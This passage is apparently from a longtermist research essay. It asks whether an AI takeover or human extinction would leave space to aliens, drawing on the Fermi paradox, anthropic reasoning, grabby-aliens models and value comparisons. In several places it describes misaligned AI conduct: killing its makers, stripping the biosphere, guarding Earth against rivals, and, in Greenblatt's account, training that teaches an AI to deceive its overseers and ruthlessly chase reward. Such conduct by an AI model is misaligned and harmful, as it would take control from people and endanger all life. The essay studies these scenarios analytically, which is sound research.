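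### The dangers of spreading

Ivliev's condition leaves out the possibility that the backups themselves could be dangerous. If r is the chance that they cause a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, the condition becomes roughly

(p − r)V > c

Because c is so small, the decision depends almost entirely on whether spreading prevents more disasters than it causes.

The AI's own copies could become its rivals. A message takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so distant copies would have to act on their own, and their goals might drift apart as they adapted to local conditions. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman warned that machines that copied themselves without limit could spread through the galaxy like an infection. Ivliev expects a cautious AI to limit how often its probes copy themselves and to keep the ability to shut them down. But a shutdown order might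 reach distant probes far too late.

Some weapons might be able to destroy a whole galactic civilisation. Self-copying probes, for example, could hunt down every settlement. More speculatively, physicists cannot rule out that empty space could collapse into a more stable state. If someone triggered this, the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

A large civilisation would have more places where someone might use such a weapon. Suppose it has 100 million independent star systems, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of starting a disaster that destroys them all. The combined risk is 1 in 10,000 a year, so the civilisation has a 63 per cent chance of being destroyed within 10,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 100,000.

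An AI that believed this might stay within a region small enough to supervise. But staying there would not protect it if aliens triggered a collapse of empty space, which could leave nowhere for anyone to live. It might instead spread so that it could watch for anyone able to trigger one. The danger is a better argument for expanding under tight control than for never expanding.

### AI as the great filter

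We might learn what AI usually does from what has happened elsewhere in the universe. The great filter is whatever step or steps make it rare for lifeless matter to develop into an expanding civilisation. It could be in our past, for example if life hardly ever begins, or in our future, if civilisations like ours nearly always fail.

*Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey 2023) raised the possibility that AI is the step at which civilisations fail. The astronomer Michael Garrett developed the idea in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He argues that AI improves much faster than space travel, so superintelligence arrives before a civilisation has self-sufficient settlements on other planets, and a disaster on its home planet then destroys the whole civilisation.

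He estimates the number of civilisations in the Milky Way that we could detect by radio with a version of the Drake equation:

N ≈ 0.01 × L

Here 0.01 is the number of such civilisations that arise each year and L is how many years each one lasts. If AI ends them after 100 to 200 years, N is only 1 or 2, which would explain why radio searches have found nobody.

The estimate is a problem for the theory. At 0.01 new civilisations a year, about 50 million would have arisen in the past five billion years. If even one in a million had left behind an AI that spread, there would have been about 50 such AIs in our galaxy. Each would have had plenty of time to cross it, since a probe moving at 1 per cent of light speed would take only about 10 million years.

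Garrett accepts that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to space travel. AI can therefore explain the silence only if it almost always destroys itself along with its makers or stays at home. He describes one way both could be destroyed, in which AI-controlled weapons start a nuclear war while the machines still need people. He also describes a superintelligence that kills its makers with a virus, but the AI would survive.

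A simpler explanation for the silence may be that civilisations rarely arise, in which case nothing needs to have destroyed them. Garrett's figure of 0.01 uses optimistic assumptions about how often life and intelligence evolve, and he notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower. If civilisations arise a billion times less often, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that the Milky Way has ever produced another one.

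### What the silence can tell us

The standard reply to Garrett is that we would be able to see an AI that used up whole galaxies. The essay *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* treats the lack of any sign of alien civilisations or their AI as evidence against AI that consumes resources without limit, though not against civilisations that destroy themselves. A commenter asked why an AI that had killed its makers would be more likely to expand than a civilisation that had survived. If both are equally likely to expand, the lack of signs is equally strong evidence against both. We may also see no signs because we are the first civilisation.

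The lack of any sign of alien civilizations is strong evidence only against some kinds of expansion. Astronomers have searched for galaxies that glow with the waste heat of enormous industries and found no obvious examples. Those searches would not have detected Ivliev's small probes, which could be lying on the Moon or an asteroid. We therefore can't rule out this kind of expansion, but it is also the least likely to shut others out, because a few dormant probes would leave them nearly all of a galaxy's resources.

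Fast expansion is harder to observe. In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that we would have noticed if just one of a million alien civilisations had transformed a billion light years of space. But if an AI set out from a billion light years away at 99 per cent of light speed, its probes would arrive only 10 million years after the first light from its departure. Observers on Earth would have a short time to see it coming, and nobody like us would evolve here after it arrived.

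If a filter ahead of us stops nearly every civilisation, an expansive AI probably isn't what stops them, so we are unlikely to face both the filter and such an AI. The economist James Miller (2018) argues in *When two existential risks are better than one* that convincing evidence for both dangers might therefore be better news than convincing evidence for only one.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a filter ahead, a 20 per cent chance of an expansive AI and a 60 per cent chance of neither. Our methods of predicting danger are equally likely to be perfect or worthless, and worthless methods have a 50 per cent chance of raising each alarm. If they raise only the alarm for the filter, the chance that we face neither danger drops to 33 per cent. If they raise both alarms, they must be worthless, and the chance returns to 60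 per cent.

### An argument from our own existence

Katja Grace of AI Impacts argues in *SIA says AI is no big threat* that we are unlikely to create an AI that spreads through the universe. She relies on the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that our existence is evidence for hypotheses under which more observers like us exist.

Suppose two explanations for the silence in our part of the universe are equally plausible. In the first, the filter is behind us, so only one civilisation ever reaches our stage, and it goes on to produce an expansive AI. In the second, the filter is ahead of us, so a thousand civilisations reach our stage, but something stops them all from expanding. There are a thousand times as many civilisations like ours in the second case, so SIA makes it a thousand times as likely as the first. The chance that we are about to create an expansive AI then falls from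 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

Even if we doubted that any filter could be reliable enough to stop a thousand civilisations, and so gave the second explanation only a 1 per cent chance at the start, SIA would raise that chance to 91 per cent. With a million civilisations, the second explanation would be almost certain.

The weak point in Grace's argument is its reliance on SIA. Advanced AI might run huge numbers of simulations of people in our position. If so, SIA would favour the hypothesis that AI does become powerful and that we live in one of its simulations, which reverses Grace's conclusion about what AI can do. Because SIA can turn a guess into near-certainty in either direction, it is a poor basis for plans.

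The main alternative is the self-sampling assumption, that we should reason as if we were drawn at random from all the observers of our kind who actually exist. Grace explains that what this implies depends on who counts as our kind. If AIs count, a universe full of them would make us extremely early among observers, so we should not expect one. If only humans count, we should expect an AI takeover, because our place in human history would be more typical if humanity ended early.

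Even if Grace is right, her argument doesn't guarantee safety. It counts against peaceful expansion through space just as much as against expansion by a hostile AI, and it makes some kind of future failure more likely. That failure could be an AI that kills everyone and then breaks down or never spreads through space.

### Whether a new species could evolve beside the AI

An AI that stayed on Earth would leave other stars open to other civilizations, but it could still prevent another intelligent species from evolving here, perhaps by destroying the biosphere. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI whose goals include only some of the things people need. Supplying the rest uses resources without advancing those goals, so the AI cuts the supply to the minimum. If its goals left out oxygen or fresh water, most complex life would die along with us. This could happen long after the takeover, once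 the AI had the technology to operate without oxygen or fresh water.

The waste heat from unlimited growth would have the same effect, but an AI that wanted unlimited growth would probably not stay on Earth. An AI content to stay for millions of years would need to keep its energy use fairly low, and it might have no reason to clear the forests or boil the oceans. Life on Earth is therefore most likely to survive under the AIs least likely to expand into space.

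The AI might guard Earth because a new intelligent species could eventually build a rival AI, just as human survivors could. Preventing this would take very little effort, since the AI could ignore animals for tens of millions of years and act only when a species began to smelt metal.

The AI would keep Earth closed to newcomers only for as long as it lasted. If it had a 1 in 100 million chance of failing each year, it would have about a 52 per cent chance of lasting 66 million years, the time humans took to evolve after the dinosaurs died out. If the yearly chance of failure were 1 in 10 million, its chance of lasting that long would be only about 0.1 per cent. If the AI failed and mammals had survived, Earth would probably still have several hundred million habitable years in which another species could evolve.

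### What each pathway leaves

Human extinction, one of the endpoints that Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish, could leave either an AI that fills the reachable universe or a planet where evolution continues. The table therefore divides the pathways by what survives and what goals it has, rather than by what happens to people. "Others" means aliens or another species from Earth.

| Pathway | Does anything from Earth expand? | Is there room for others? |
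|---|---|---|
| One misaligned AI takes over, with open-ended goals | Very probably | Only where others arrive first |
| One misaligned AI takes over, with limited goals | Perhaps a few probes | Yes in space, but probably not on Earth while the AI lasts |
| Many self-sufficient AIs escape human control or fight | Very probably, since only one has to | Only where others arrive first |
| AIs fight while they still need people, and both die out | No, unless a new species does | Yes, including on Earth if enough animals survive |
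| Human influence fades and the economy keeps growing | Probably through the Milky Way, less certainly to other galaxies | Little in the Milky Way, perhaps a great deal beyond it |
| Slow damage ends in permanent collapse | No, unless a new species eventually does | Yes in space, and on Earth if the survivors die out |
| War or disease kills everyone before machines can maintain themselves | No, unless a new species does | Yes, including on Earth if enough animals survive |
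| War or disease kills everyone after machines can maintain themselves | Possibly, depending on the machines' goals | Little if the machines expand |
| A small group seizes lasting power | Probably, unless the rulers forbid it | Little if they expand, and otherwise yes in space but not on Earth |

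## How much of our region other civilisations would settle

If AI destroyed humanity and never left Earth, the rest of the reachable universe would be open to aliens, but there may not be any. Researchers estimate in three steps how common expanding civilisations are. They start with a wide range of guesses about how often civilisations arise. They then give less weight to guesses that don't fit the Fermi observation, which is that we see no sign of other civilisations. Finally, they decide what we can infer from our own existence. People who agree on the first two steps can reach opposite conclusions at the third.

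### How often civilisations arise

The Drake equation multiplies several factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins, to estimate how many civilisations our galaxy contains. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that using single guesses makes an empty galaxy look far more surprising than it is.

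"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" has an example in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If we set every factor to its average of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would then expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because sometimes several factors are small together and their product is tiny.

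The real factors are even more uncertain. Nobody knows how easily life begins, because chemists have not worked out which reactions produced it or how much of a planet could have hosted them. Sandberg and colleagues' middle estimate is that life begins about once per habitable planet, but they give roughly a one-in-three chance that this is wrong by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰. They also assume that between 0.1 and 100 per cent of planets with life produce intelligence, and that detectable civilisations last between 100 and 10 billion years.

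These assumptions give an average of 27 million civilisations in the Milky Way, but nearly all of that average comes from the most optimistic combinations. The median is 0.32. The assumptions also imply a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

That figure depends heavily on how little we know about the origin of life. When Sandberg and colleagues instead randomly combined published guesses for each factor, they got a 10 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The 10 per cent figure probably understates the uncertainty, because most of the guesses were single numbers rather than ranges.

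### What the empty sky rules out

How much the Fermi observation changes these odds depends on what we think we have observed.

| Evidence | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No signals from 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| No civilisation within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No sign of galaxy-wide industry in 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
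| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

Radio silence from nearby stars is weak evidence that civilisations are rare, because they could be common and still be farther away. The absence of settlers is much stronger evidence, since a single civilisation at any time in the past few billion years could have spread across the galaxy. But it is strong only if settlers would stay and we would notice them. We might not notice them if they sent only the small probes Ivliev describes. He cites a proposal to search images of the Moon for alien artefacts.

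The lack of any sign of other civilisations is only weak evidence that civilisations like ours are short-lived. It lowers the estimate of how often life begins by a factor of up to 10³⁷ but hardly changes the estimate of how long civilisations last, because the estimate of how often life begins was already much more uncertain.

These figures are for civilisations that we could detect today. The future of our region also depends on civilisations that have not evolved yet, and on how many of them will expand.

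### Two ways to reason from our own existence

The same evidence can support opposite conclusions under the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions. Suppose two kinds of universe are equally plausible. In a sparse universe, one civilisation reaches our stage in a region the size of ours, and it sees no aliens. In a crowded universe, 100 civilisations do, but 60 of them can already see aliens.

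| | Sparse universe | Crowded universe |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations at our stage | 1 | 100 |
| Civilisations that see an empty sky | 1 | 40 |
| Chance under self-indication | 2% | 98% |
| Chance under self-sampling | 71% | 29% |

Under self-indication, we weight each universe by the number of civilisations in our position, which is 40 times as large in the crowded universe. Under self-sampling, we weight each universe by the share of its civilisations that see an empty sky, as we do. That share is 100 per cent in the sparse universe and only 40 per cent in the crowded one, so the sparse universe becomes more likely.

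A standard objection to self-indication is the story of the presumptuous philosopher, who is so sure that the universe contains many observers that he keeps betting on it, and goes deeply into debt, as experiment after experiment goes against him. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, finds a version of this problem in his own calculations. Even if our initial uncertainty about how common expanding civilisations are spans a hundred orders of magnitude, self-indication narrows the range to about three. He considers self-indication the weakest part of his argument.

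### Acting as if the universe is crowded

Someone who rejects self-indication might still have to act as if it were true. If the universe is large enough, it contains exact copies of each of us, on planets exactly like Earth. The copies reason as we do and reach the same decisions.

Suppose there are 40 copies of you in the crowded universe and one in the sparse universe. You still think the two universes are equally likely. But if you decide to do something good, all 40 copies do it in the crowded universe, so your choice does 40 times as much good there. You should therefore give the crowded universe 40 times as much weight, as someone who accepted self-indication would.

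This reasoning works in several decision theories. Under evidential decision theory, you choose the action that would be the best news about the world, and your action is evidence of what your copies do. Under functional and updateless decision theory, you choose as if you were deciding the result of your reasoning everywhere it takes place, including in your copies. But under causal decision theory, only the effects of your own action count, so the copies make no difference.

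The argument also depends on wanting as much total good as possible. If you care instead about the average quality of life, the good done by 40 copies counts for less because it is spread over a more populous universe, so you would behave more like someone who accepts self-sampling.

Crowding also reduces what each civilisation has to gain. If each of the 40 copies lived in a civilisation that would settle a twentieth as much space as the lone civilisation, the total at stake in the crowded universe would be only twice what the lone civilisation has at stake.

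### A universe that fills up

Olson models expanding civilisations as bubbles that appear at random and grow at the same speed in every direction. We see a civilisation's light before its probes arrive. If the probes travel at speed v and light at speed c, then (v/c)³ of the civilisations whose light could have reached us by now could also have reached us in person. We know that none has. Under self-indication, expanding civilisations should be about as common as that allows, and the chance that at least one is visible somewhere in the sky is

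1 − (v/c)³

The table shows the results for several speeds. The last column uses Olson's formula for the case where astronomers search the whole sky and find nobody.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Chance that at least one is visible | Share of the universe that stays empty forever if none is |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99% | 43% |
| 50% | 88% | 5% |
| 80% | 49% | 1% |
| 99% | 3% | less than 1% |

Even if we see no signs of other civilisations, they could still eventually fill the universe, provided that probes can travel at half the speed of light or more. Most of the settlers would come from civilisations that appeared too recently for us to see, or that don't exist yet.

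This model also supports Grace's argument that self-indication makes our own expansion less likely. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) let q be the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand, and v the top speed of expansion. They show that self-indication divides the probability we first gave to each value of q by q, and to each value of v by v³, because lower values leave more empty space in which civilisations like ours can appear. If we begin by thinking it equally likely that 1 per cent or 10 per cent of civilisations expand, we should end up 91 per cent confident in the lower figure. If we begin by thinking top speeds of 10 and 90 per cent of light speed are equally likely, we should end up more than 99.8 per cent confident in the lower one.

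Olson and Ord treat this as a test of self-indication. Engineers are already working on a probe meant to travel at 20 per cent of light speed. If much faster craft proved practical, that would count against self-indication. A search of the sky that found no other civilisations would move the estimated speed back towards our original guess.

These pessimistic odds have little effect on how much space other civilisations would take. If each civilisation is a tenth as likely to survive and expand, self-indication implies that ten times as many arise in the first place, so the number that expand stays about the same. The exception is if expansion is practically impossible, because then no civilisation would settle any space.

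A 2019 simulation combined all three steps. It used a version of Sandberg and colleagues' range in which life was much rarer in the middle estimate. It assumed that civilisations typically appear about 4.5 billion years after their planets form, and that their probes travel at 80 per cent of light speed and stop regularly to regain speed. It then followed about 100,000 points, representing 400 billion galaxies, until 60 billion years after the Big Bang.

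Under self-indication, probes from Earth were the first to reach only about 5 per cent of the reachable universe. If Earth had sent none, other civilisations would eventually have settled 64 per cent of that space, and the other 36 per cent would have stayed empty. (The simulation's summary rounds these figures to 70 and 30.) So less than 2 per cent of the whole reachable universe would stay empty as a result of Earth sending no probes.

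The 5 per cent is an average over very different universes, raised by a few that are much emptier. At the median density of civilisations, Earth would get only 0.5 per cent. The 64 per cent estimate ranged from 49 to 81 per cent under different assumptions about when planets form and how long civilisations take to evolve.

### Why we might be early

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) starts from the puzzle of why humanity appeared so early. About 95 per cent of stars will outlive the sun, and some will last 2,000 times as long. If a civilisation requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce one. Most civilisations should therefore appear around long-lived stars in the distant future. Unless there are very few hard steps and no planet stays habitable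 for very long, more than 99 per cent of them should appear after us.

Expanding civilisations could explain why we appeared so early in the universe's history. If they fill the universe within a few billion years, no civilisation like ours can appear afterwards, so we are not early among the civilisations that ever exist.

The model has three inputs, and Hanson and colleagues estimate each from something we can observe. From Earth's history, they estimate between 3 and 12 hard steps, with 6 as the middle estimate. They estimate how often expanding civilisations arise by assuming that today is a typical date for one to begin. They infer the speed of expansion from our not seeing any such civilisations. Slow expanders would appear as huge patches in our sky, but few observers would see very fast ones before they arrived. Speeds below about a third of light speed therefore fit the evidence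 badly.

"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" estimates that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one 200 million to 2 billion years from now. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the largest of these territories would be less than 0.2 per cent of the roughly 20 billion galaxies we could reach if nobody else were there.

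The speed estimate is less certain than the rest because it assumes that settled galaxies look different from unsettled ones. Hanson and colleagues accept that the differences might be too subtle for us to have noticed. If so, expansion could be slower, and astronomers might find the edges of alien territory as long arcs across the sky. If expansion were as quiet as Ivliev suggests, the model would put limits on the number of civilisations, but not on how they spread.

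### The dispute over who counts

*Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) uses many of the same inputs but reaches a different conclusion. It varies eight quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, how long planets stay habitable, how many civilisations expand and how fast. Under its middle set of starting assumptions, the median is about one civilisation in a region the size of the observable universe.

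Under the self-indication assumption, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1 per cent. Under the self-sampling assumption, it is about 85 per cent, so the model implies the same chance that there are no expanding civilisations in our future light cone, the part of space and time that anything leaving Earth could affect. More optimistic assumptions about how easily civilisations arise lower this figure to 64 per cent, and more pessimistic ones raise it to 92 per cent.

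This is surprising because Hanson and colleagues implicitly use self-sampling too. But according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, they compare us with two different groups. When they estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history, they in effect compare us with civilisations on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth. When they argue that we are early, they compare us with civilisations on all planets.

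If we use only the first group, we aren't especially early, because stars like the sun will largely stop forming and their planets won't last long. If we use only the second, the short life of our planet is evidence that long-lived planets rarely produce civilisations, or that there are few hard steps. Either would remove most of the puzzle that aliens were supposed to explain.

This is a good reason to doubt that our timing alone shows the universe is filling up. The reason would be much weaker if astronomers learned that long-lived planets are suitable for advanced life.

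### Why red dwarfs matter

Most long-lived stars are red dwarfs, which are small and dim. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses one estimate that they have about 50 times as many rocky planets as stars more like the sun. To stay warm, these planets have to orbit so close that one side may always face the star, and flares can expose them to intense radiation. But the center cites a 2017 argument by Gale that photosynthesis, and perhaps complex life, may be possible there. Hanson and colleagues add that many planets are probably covered by oceans, where these problems would matter much less.

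Under self-sampling, the answer can reverse the conclusion. Suppose first that only planets like Earth are habitable. Perhaps half of all civilisations in a sparse universe would appear as early as ours and see an empty sky, compared with a fifth in a crowded universe. Our observations would then be two and a half times as likely in the sparse universe.

Now suppose that planets around red dwarfs stay habitable for trillions of years. In a sparse universe, perhaps only one civilisation in 1,000 would appear as early as ours. In a crowded universe, about a fifth still would, because expanding civilisations would prevent later ones from appearing. Our early appearance would therefore be about 200 times as likely in a crowded universe as in a sparse one.

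The numbers are invented, but the Center on Long-Term Risk finds the same pattern. Self-indication implies that there are many other expanding civilisations in our future light cone, whether or not one is certain that red-dwarf planets can support advanced life. If one is certain, self-sampling also implies that there are probably some.

Certainty is hard to reach, though. In one test, the center began with only a 0.3 per cent chance that no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years. Self-sampling raised this to 55 per cent, because short-lived planets make us more typical. The chance that we are alone was still 58 per cent. So self-sampling has its own version of the presumptuous philosopher problem, because it can make someone fairly sure that red dwarfs are barren without looking at any. Telescope evidence would be a much better basis for a conclusion, and it could change the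 self-sampling estimate more than any further argument.

### How much others would recover

The most useful figure for judging how bad human extinction would be is the share of Earth's potential territory that other civilisations would settle if nobody from Earth did. The essay series beginning with *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* later estimated this share from the two simulations.

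| What the decision takes into account | 2019 simulation | Center on Long-Term Risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Only our own Earth | 1% at most | 50% at most |
| All our copies, weighted by how much space each civilisation would settle | 64% | 84% |
| All our copies, counted equally | slightly more than 64% | 90% |

The choice of decision theory matters more than the choice of simulation. The 2019 simulation implies that others would settle most of what Earth failed to settle if we take our copies into account, but that almost all of it would stay empty if we ignore them, largely because of its deliberate assumption that life is rare.

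The series describes 84 per cent as a minimum, because another species from Earth might also expand if humans died out. But the figure is approximate, because it comes from measuring areas on one of the center's graphs. It leaves out the stars that would burn out before later settlers arrived, and a rough correction for this lowers it to 79 per cent. The estimate also assumes that our copies' choices count, which causal decision theorists reject.

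People can take self-indication seriously without believing its conclusion. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes a comment in which Ord says he thinks we are more likely to be alone in the region we could affect, though he considers the alternative quite plausible.

Someone unsure which assumption to accept could average the results, weighting each assumption by how likely it is to be right. Suppose that other civilisations would recover 90 per cent of Earth's territory if they exist, that they almost certainly exist if self-indication is right, and that they have a 15 per cent chance of existing if self-sampling is right. With even odds between the two assumptions, the expected share is about 52 per cent. The evidence doesn't require even odds, but concluding that the share is close to zero or close to 100 per cent requires great confidence about an unsettled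 question in philosophy.

### Racing for the same galaxies

These models assume that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, so a delay of 100 million years could mean losing many more galaxies than the 2 per cent lost to cosmic expansion. Suppose that a civilisation from Earth and its neighbours on every side expand at the same speed and, without the delay, would meet after a billion years. If the civilisation from Earth sets out 100 million years late, its neighbours advance further before they meet it, and the border forms 5 per cent closer to Earth. Ignoring the expansion of space, the territory inside the border is about 14 per cent smaller.

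If the meeting would have come after only 200 million years, the same delay would reduce the territory by 58 per cent. After a delay of 400 million years, the neighbours would have reached Earth. A new species that needed tens of millions of years to evolve could therefore inherit most of humanity's region if the nearest aliens were far away, but much less if they were close.

Other civilisations are unlikely to affect anyone soon. In one crowded universe that fits the Center on Long-Term Risk model especially well, about 7,000 expanding civilisations appear in a region the size of the observable universe, and they already control 22 per cent of it. Even there, the chance that light from one of them first reaches Earth in the next century is about 1 in 20 million. A civilisation from Earth would get only about 0.1 per cent of its future light cone, but that would include at least 100,000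 galaxies.

### Conflict and trade

Hanson and colleagues' estimates of final territory assume, rather than predict, that two expanding civilisations both stop when they meet. Forethought argues that a star system's owners could hold it against a much stronger attacker. If so, an invader would have little to gain, which gives the assumption some support.

If they did fight, each side could expect to end up with less territory on average. The Center on Long-Term Risk models a war in which each civilisation's chance of winning matches its share of the territory, and the winner gets only what it could have reached by itself. Suppose two civilisations each hold half of a region, and either could have settled 80 per cent of it alone. Without a war, each keeps 50 per cent. If they fight, each has an even chance of ending up with 80 per cent or nothing, an average of 40 per cent. The remaining fifth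 of the region is never settled, because the winner can't reach it in time.

A high chance of such wars would weaken the case for acting as if the universe is crowded. Someone who wanted to maximise total good would have less to gain in a crowded universe, and might do better to plan for one with no other civilisations near Earth.

Trade could have the opposite effect. Civilisations with different values might each want something that the other could provide using few resources. For example, a civilisation that cared about suffering could offer a neighbour something in return for using something like an anaesthetic in experiments on minds that could suffer. In the center's model of trade, deals are worthwhile across 37 per cent of the space that others control under one set of assumptions, and 90 per cent under a more generous set. If deals were good enough, even people who care about average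 welfare should plan for a crowded universe, because more would depend on what they did there.

The center's model allows this trade with anyone in the reachable universe, but the center acknowledges that a civilisation may be able to bargain only with those close enough to receive a message and reply.

AI would probably conduct these negotiations on both sides. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this is the main reason to care about such distant meetings now, since the first powerful AI systems might lock in values or commitments that would still govern their successors when those successors met aliens. The dangers it has studied between rival AIs on Earth, such as incompatible commitments and threats that one side has to carry out, could then recur between AIs from different galaxies.

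In the worst kind of conflict, someone might trigger a collapse of empty space, which could leave nothing to divide. In one of the center's examples, the collapse would eventually destroy about half of the universe even if only one civilisation in 1,000 ever set it off. Groups of galaxies would be safe from one another only after about 200 billion years, when the expansion of space had carried them too far apart. A cautious civilisation might therefore devote fewer resources to expansion and use what it already had while it could.

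## Whether expansion by AI or by aliens would be worth having

If an AI or aliens settled the galaxies humanity could have reached, how much we lost would depend on what they did there. They might fill the galaxies with happy lives, machinery that nobody enjoys, or suffering. Some researchers think a future run by misaligned AI would be almost worthless, while others think it could be about as good as a human one. They disagree mainly about whether the AI would be conscious, whether morality depends on human attitudes, and whether suffering matters more than happiness.

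The fairest way to compare civilisations is to ask what each would do with the same resources, such as one galaxy. The usual standard is a human civilisation whose AI does what people want, but even that could fall far short of the best possible future. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) treats the value of a future as the product of several factors, so a civilisation that did 60 per cent as well as possible on each of five factors would achieve only about 8 per cent of the possible value.

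### Soares's odds

In 2022, Soares sorted possible futures into seven groups, from a strong utopia to a strong dystopia, and gave rough odds for what would happen under humans with superintelligent AI that does what they want, humans without superintelligence, aliens, and misaligned AI.

If humans never build superintelligence, he thinks they will probably lose their region of space. He gives a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens take it, a 30 per cent chance that misaligned AI built by aliens does, and a 20 per cent chance that humans keep it.

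| Outcome | Odds | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 1 | 3% |
| Weak utopia | 5 | 15% |
| Pretty good | 7 | 21% |
| "Meh", with conscious beings | 5 | 15% |
| "Meh", without conscious beings | 14 | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | 1 | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | about 0 | less than 0.5% |

The first three rows add up to 39 per cent. Soares expects almost nothing good from misaligned AI, so even if every human future were good, aliens would have to produce good futures about 40 per cent of the time. Futures without conscious beings are more likely than misaligned AI alone would explain, because Soares suspects many aliens aren't conscious either.

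He still thinks an alien future would usually be far less valuable than a human one. He expects value to fall by a large factor at each step from humans with superintelligence, to humans without it, to aliens, to misaligned AI.

Soares ranks aliens above AI because of how each would get its values. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families and couldn't work out how much each kind act would help their genes, so they evolved a rough concern for others. Civilisation then arose before evolution could narrow that concern. Other social species might go through something similar. Developers instead train an AI to do well at chosen tasks, and Soares expects the resulting goals to have much less in common with ours.

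He also thinks consciousness may be an accident of our evolutionary history. To show that a process can achieve a great deal without thinking or feeling, he imagines a time machine that takes random actions and resets the universe unless it ends up full of paper clips. In the universe that survived, machines would build and defend paper-clip factories as if a brilliant planner were directing them.

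Soares wants humans to share the future with other minds. He hopes people will create conscious machines, and he thinks meeting aliens would improve the future even if it left humans with fewer galaxies. But someone can care about other minds without approving of everything they do. If one alien species were about to wipe out another, someone who cared about both would try to protect the victims.

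### What an AI takeover would be worth

Greenblatt is more optimistic. He guesses, with little confidence, that a future run by AI that had seized power would have 10 to 30 per cent of the value of one under human control, and a future run by aliens 50 to 90 per cent. He rates aliens highly partly because they would be in much the same position as us, so he thinks we should be fairly willing to swap places with them.

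He expects less from an AI that has taken over, because the takeover is evidence that its training went wrong. He imagines an AI that spends the equivalent of 100 million years learning to predict low-quality web text. Developers then reward it for results, which teaches it to trick its overseers and pursue rewards ruthlessly. If people kept control, they could think for as long as they liked about which minds deserved power before handing it over.

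*Matthew Barnett's Shortform* argues that AIs that don't share human preferences will still probably be conscious, and that they will have learned our social and moral concepts from human data. Barnett would be happy to give them some control of the future, as he would human children. He finds it bizarre to rank aliens above AI, since people train AI on human data and try to align it, but have no influence over how aliens develop.

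When Greenblatt asked for a number, Barnett said unaligned AI built tomorrow would have 15 per cent of the value of aligned AI built tomorrow, which is within Greenblatt's range. But the two numbers don't measure the same thing, because Barnett cares especially about people alive now. For the same reason, he gave aligned AI built in 100 years only 50 per cent. If all that matters is total well-being, he thinks aligning AI may make little difference either way.

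His reason is that few people want to fill the universe with happy beings. He expects people with aligned AI to use it mainly to make themselves and their families richer. Whether the machines doing the work were conscious would then depend on whether conscious or unconscious machines were cheaper to run, as it would if AI were in charge. People might even do less good than an AI if they preserved natural landscapes where the AI would have built computers full of happy minds.

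A commenter replied that most future beings probably won't be by-products of economic production. People might create some of them deliberately, to give them good lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that minds designed to be happy would produce much more happiness from the same resources than minds designed to work.

A small amount of altruism could therefore make a large difference. Suppose minds designed for happiness produce 1,000 times as much happiness as working minds, and an AI civilisation creates only working minds. If humans used 1 per cent of their resources for happy minds and the rest for working minds, the AI's future would be worth 9 per cent as much as theirs. If they used only 0.01 per cent for happy minds, it would be worth 91 per cent as much. So Barnett could be right about how most people would use their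 wealth and still be wrong about the total value, if a few altruists controlled enough of the wealth.

### Whether an AI would feel anything

Barnett argues that consciousness is probably not rare. Many people think octopuses are conscious, yet our last common ancestor with them was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in octopuses and humans, it may arise in many kinds of complex mind. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by how a brain processes information, and a computer could process information in the same way.

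The octopus is better evidence about aliens than about AI, because octopuses and humans both evolved as animals that had to find food and avoid injury. Soares warns against assuming that similar behaviour comes with similar experience. A dog sneezes for the same reasons as a person, but that doesn't show it then thinks "I sneezed". He is about 90 per cent confident that if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1 per cent would be conscious.

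Doubt about whether AI would be conscious isn't enough to make its future nearly worthless. If AI had a 70 per cent chance of being conscious, and a conscious AI would do as much good as people, its future would have 70 per cent of the value of ours on average. Soares's conclusion requires confidence either that AI would feel nothing or that it would do little good even if conscious.

Barnett thinks a conscious AI could get satisfaction from a goal that seems pointless to us. He argues that a person's wish for a luxury watch is no nobler than an AI's wish for a paper clip, but fulfilling either could make someone happy. Some utilitarians would value fulfilling an AI's preferences even if the AI felt nothing. Christiano doubts that such satisfaction would add much value. If an AI wants some object that happens to be conscious, he expects the AI to create little valuable experience, because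 it isn't trying to.

### Choosing a successor

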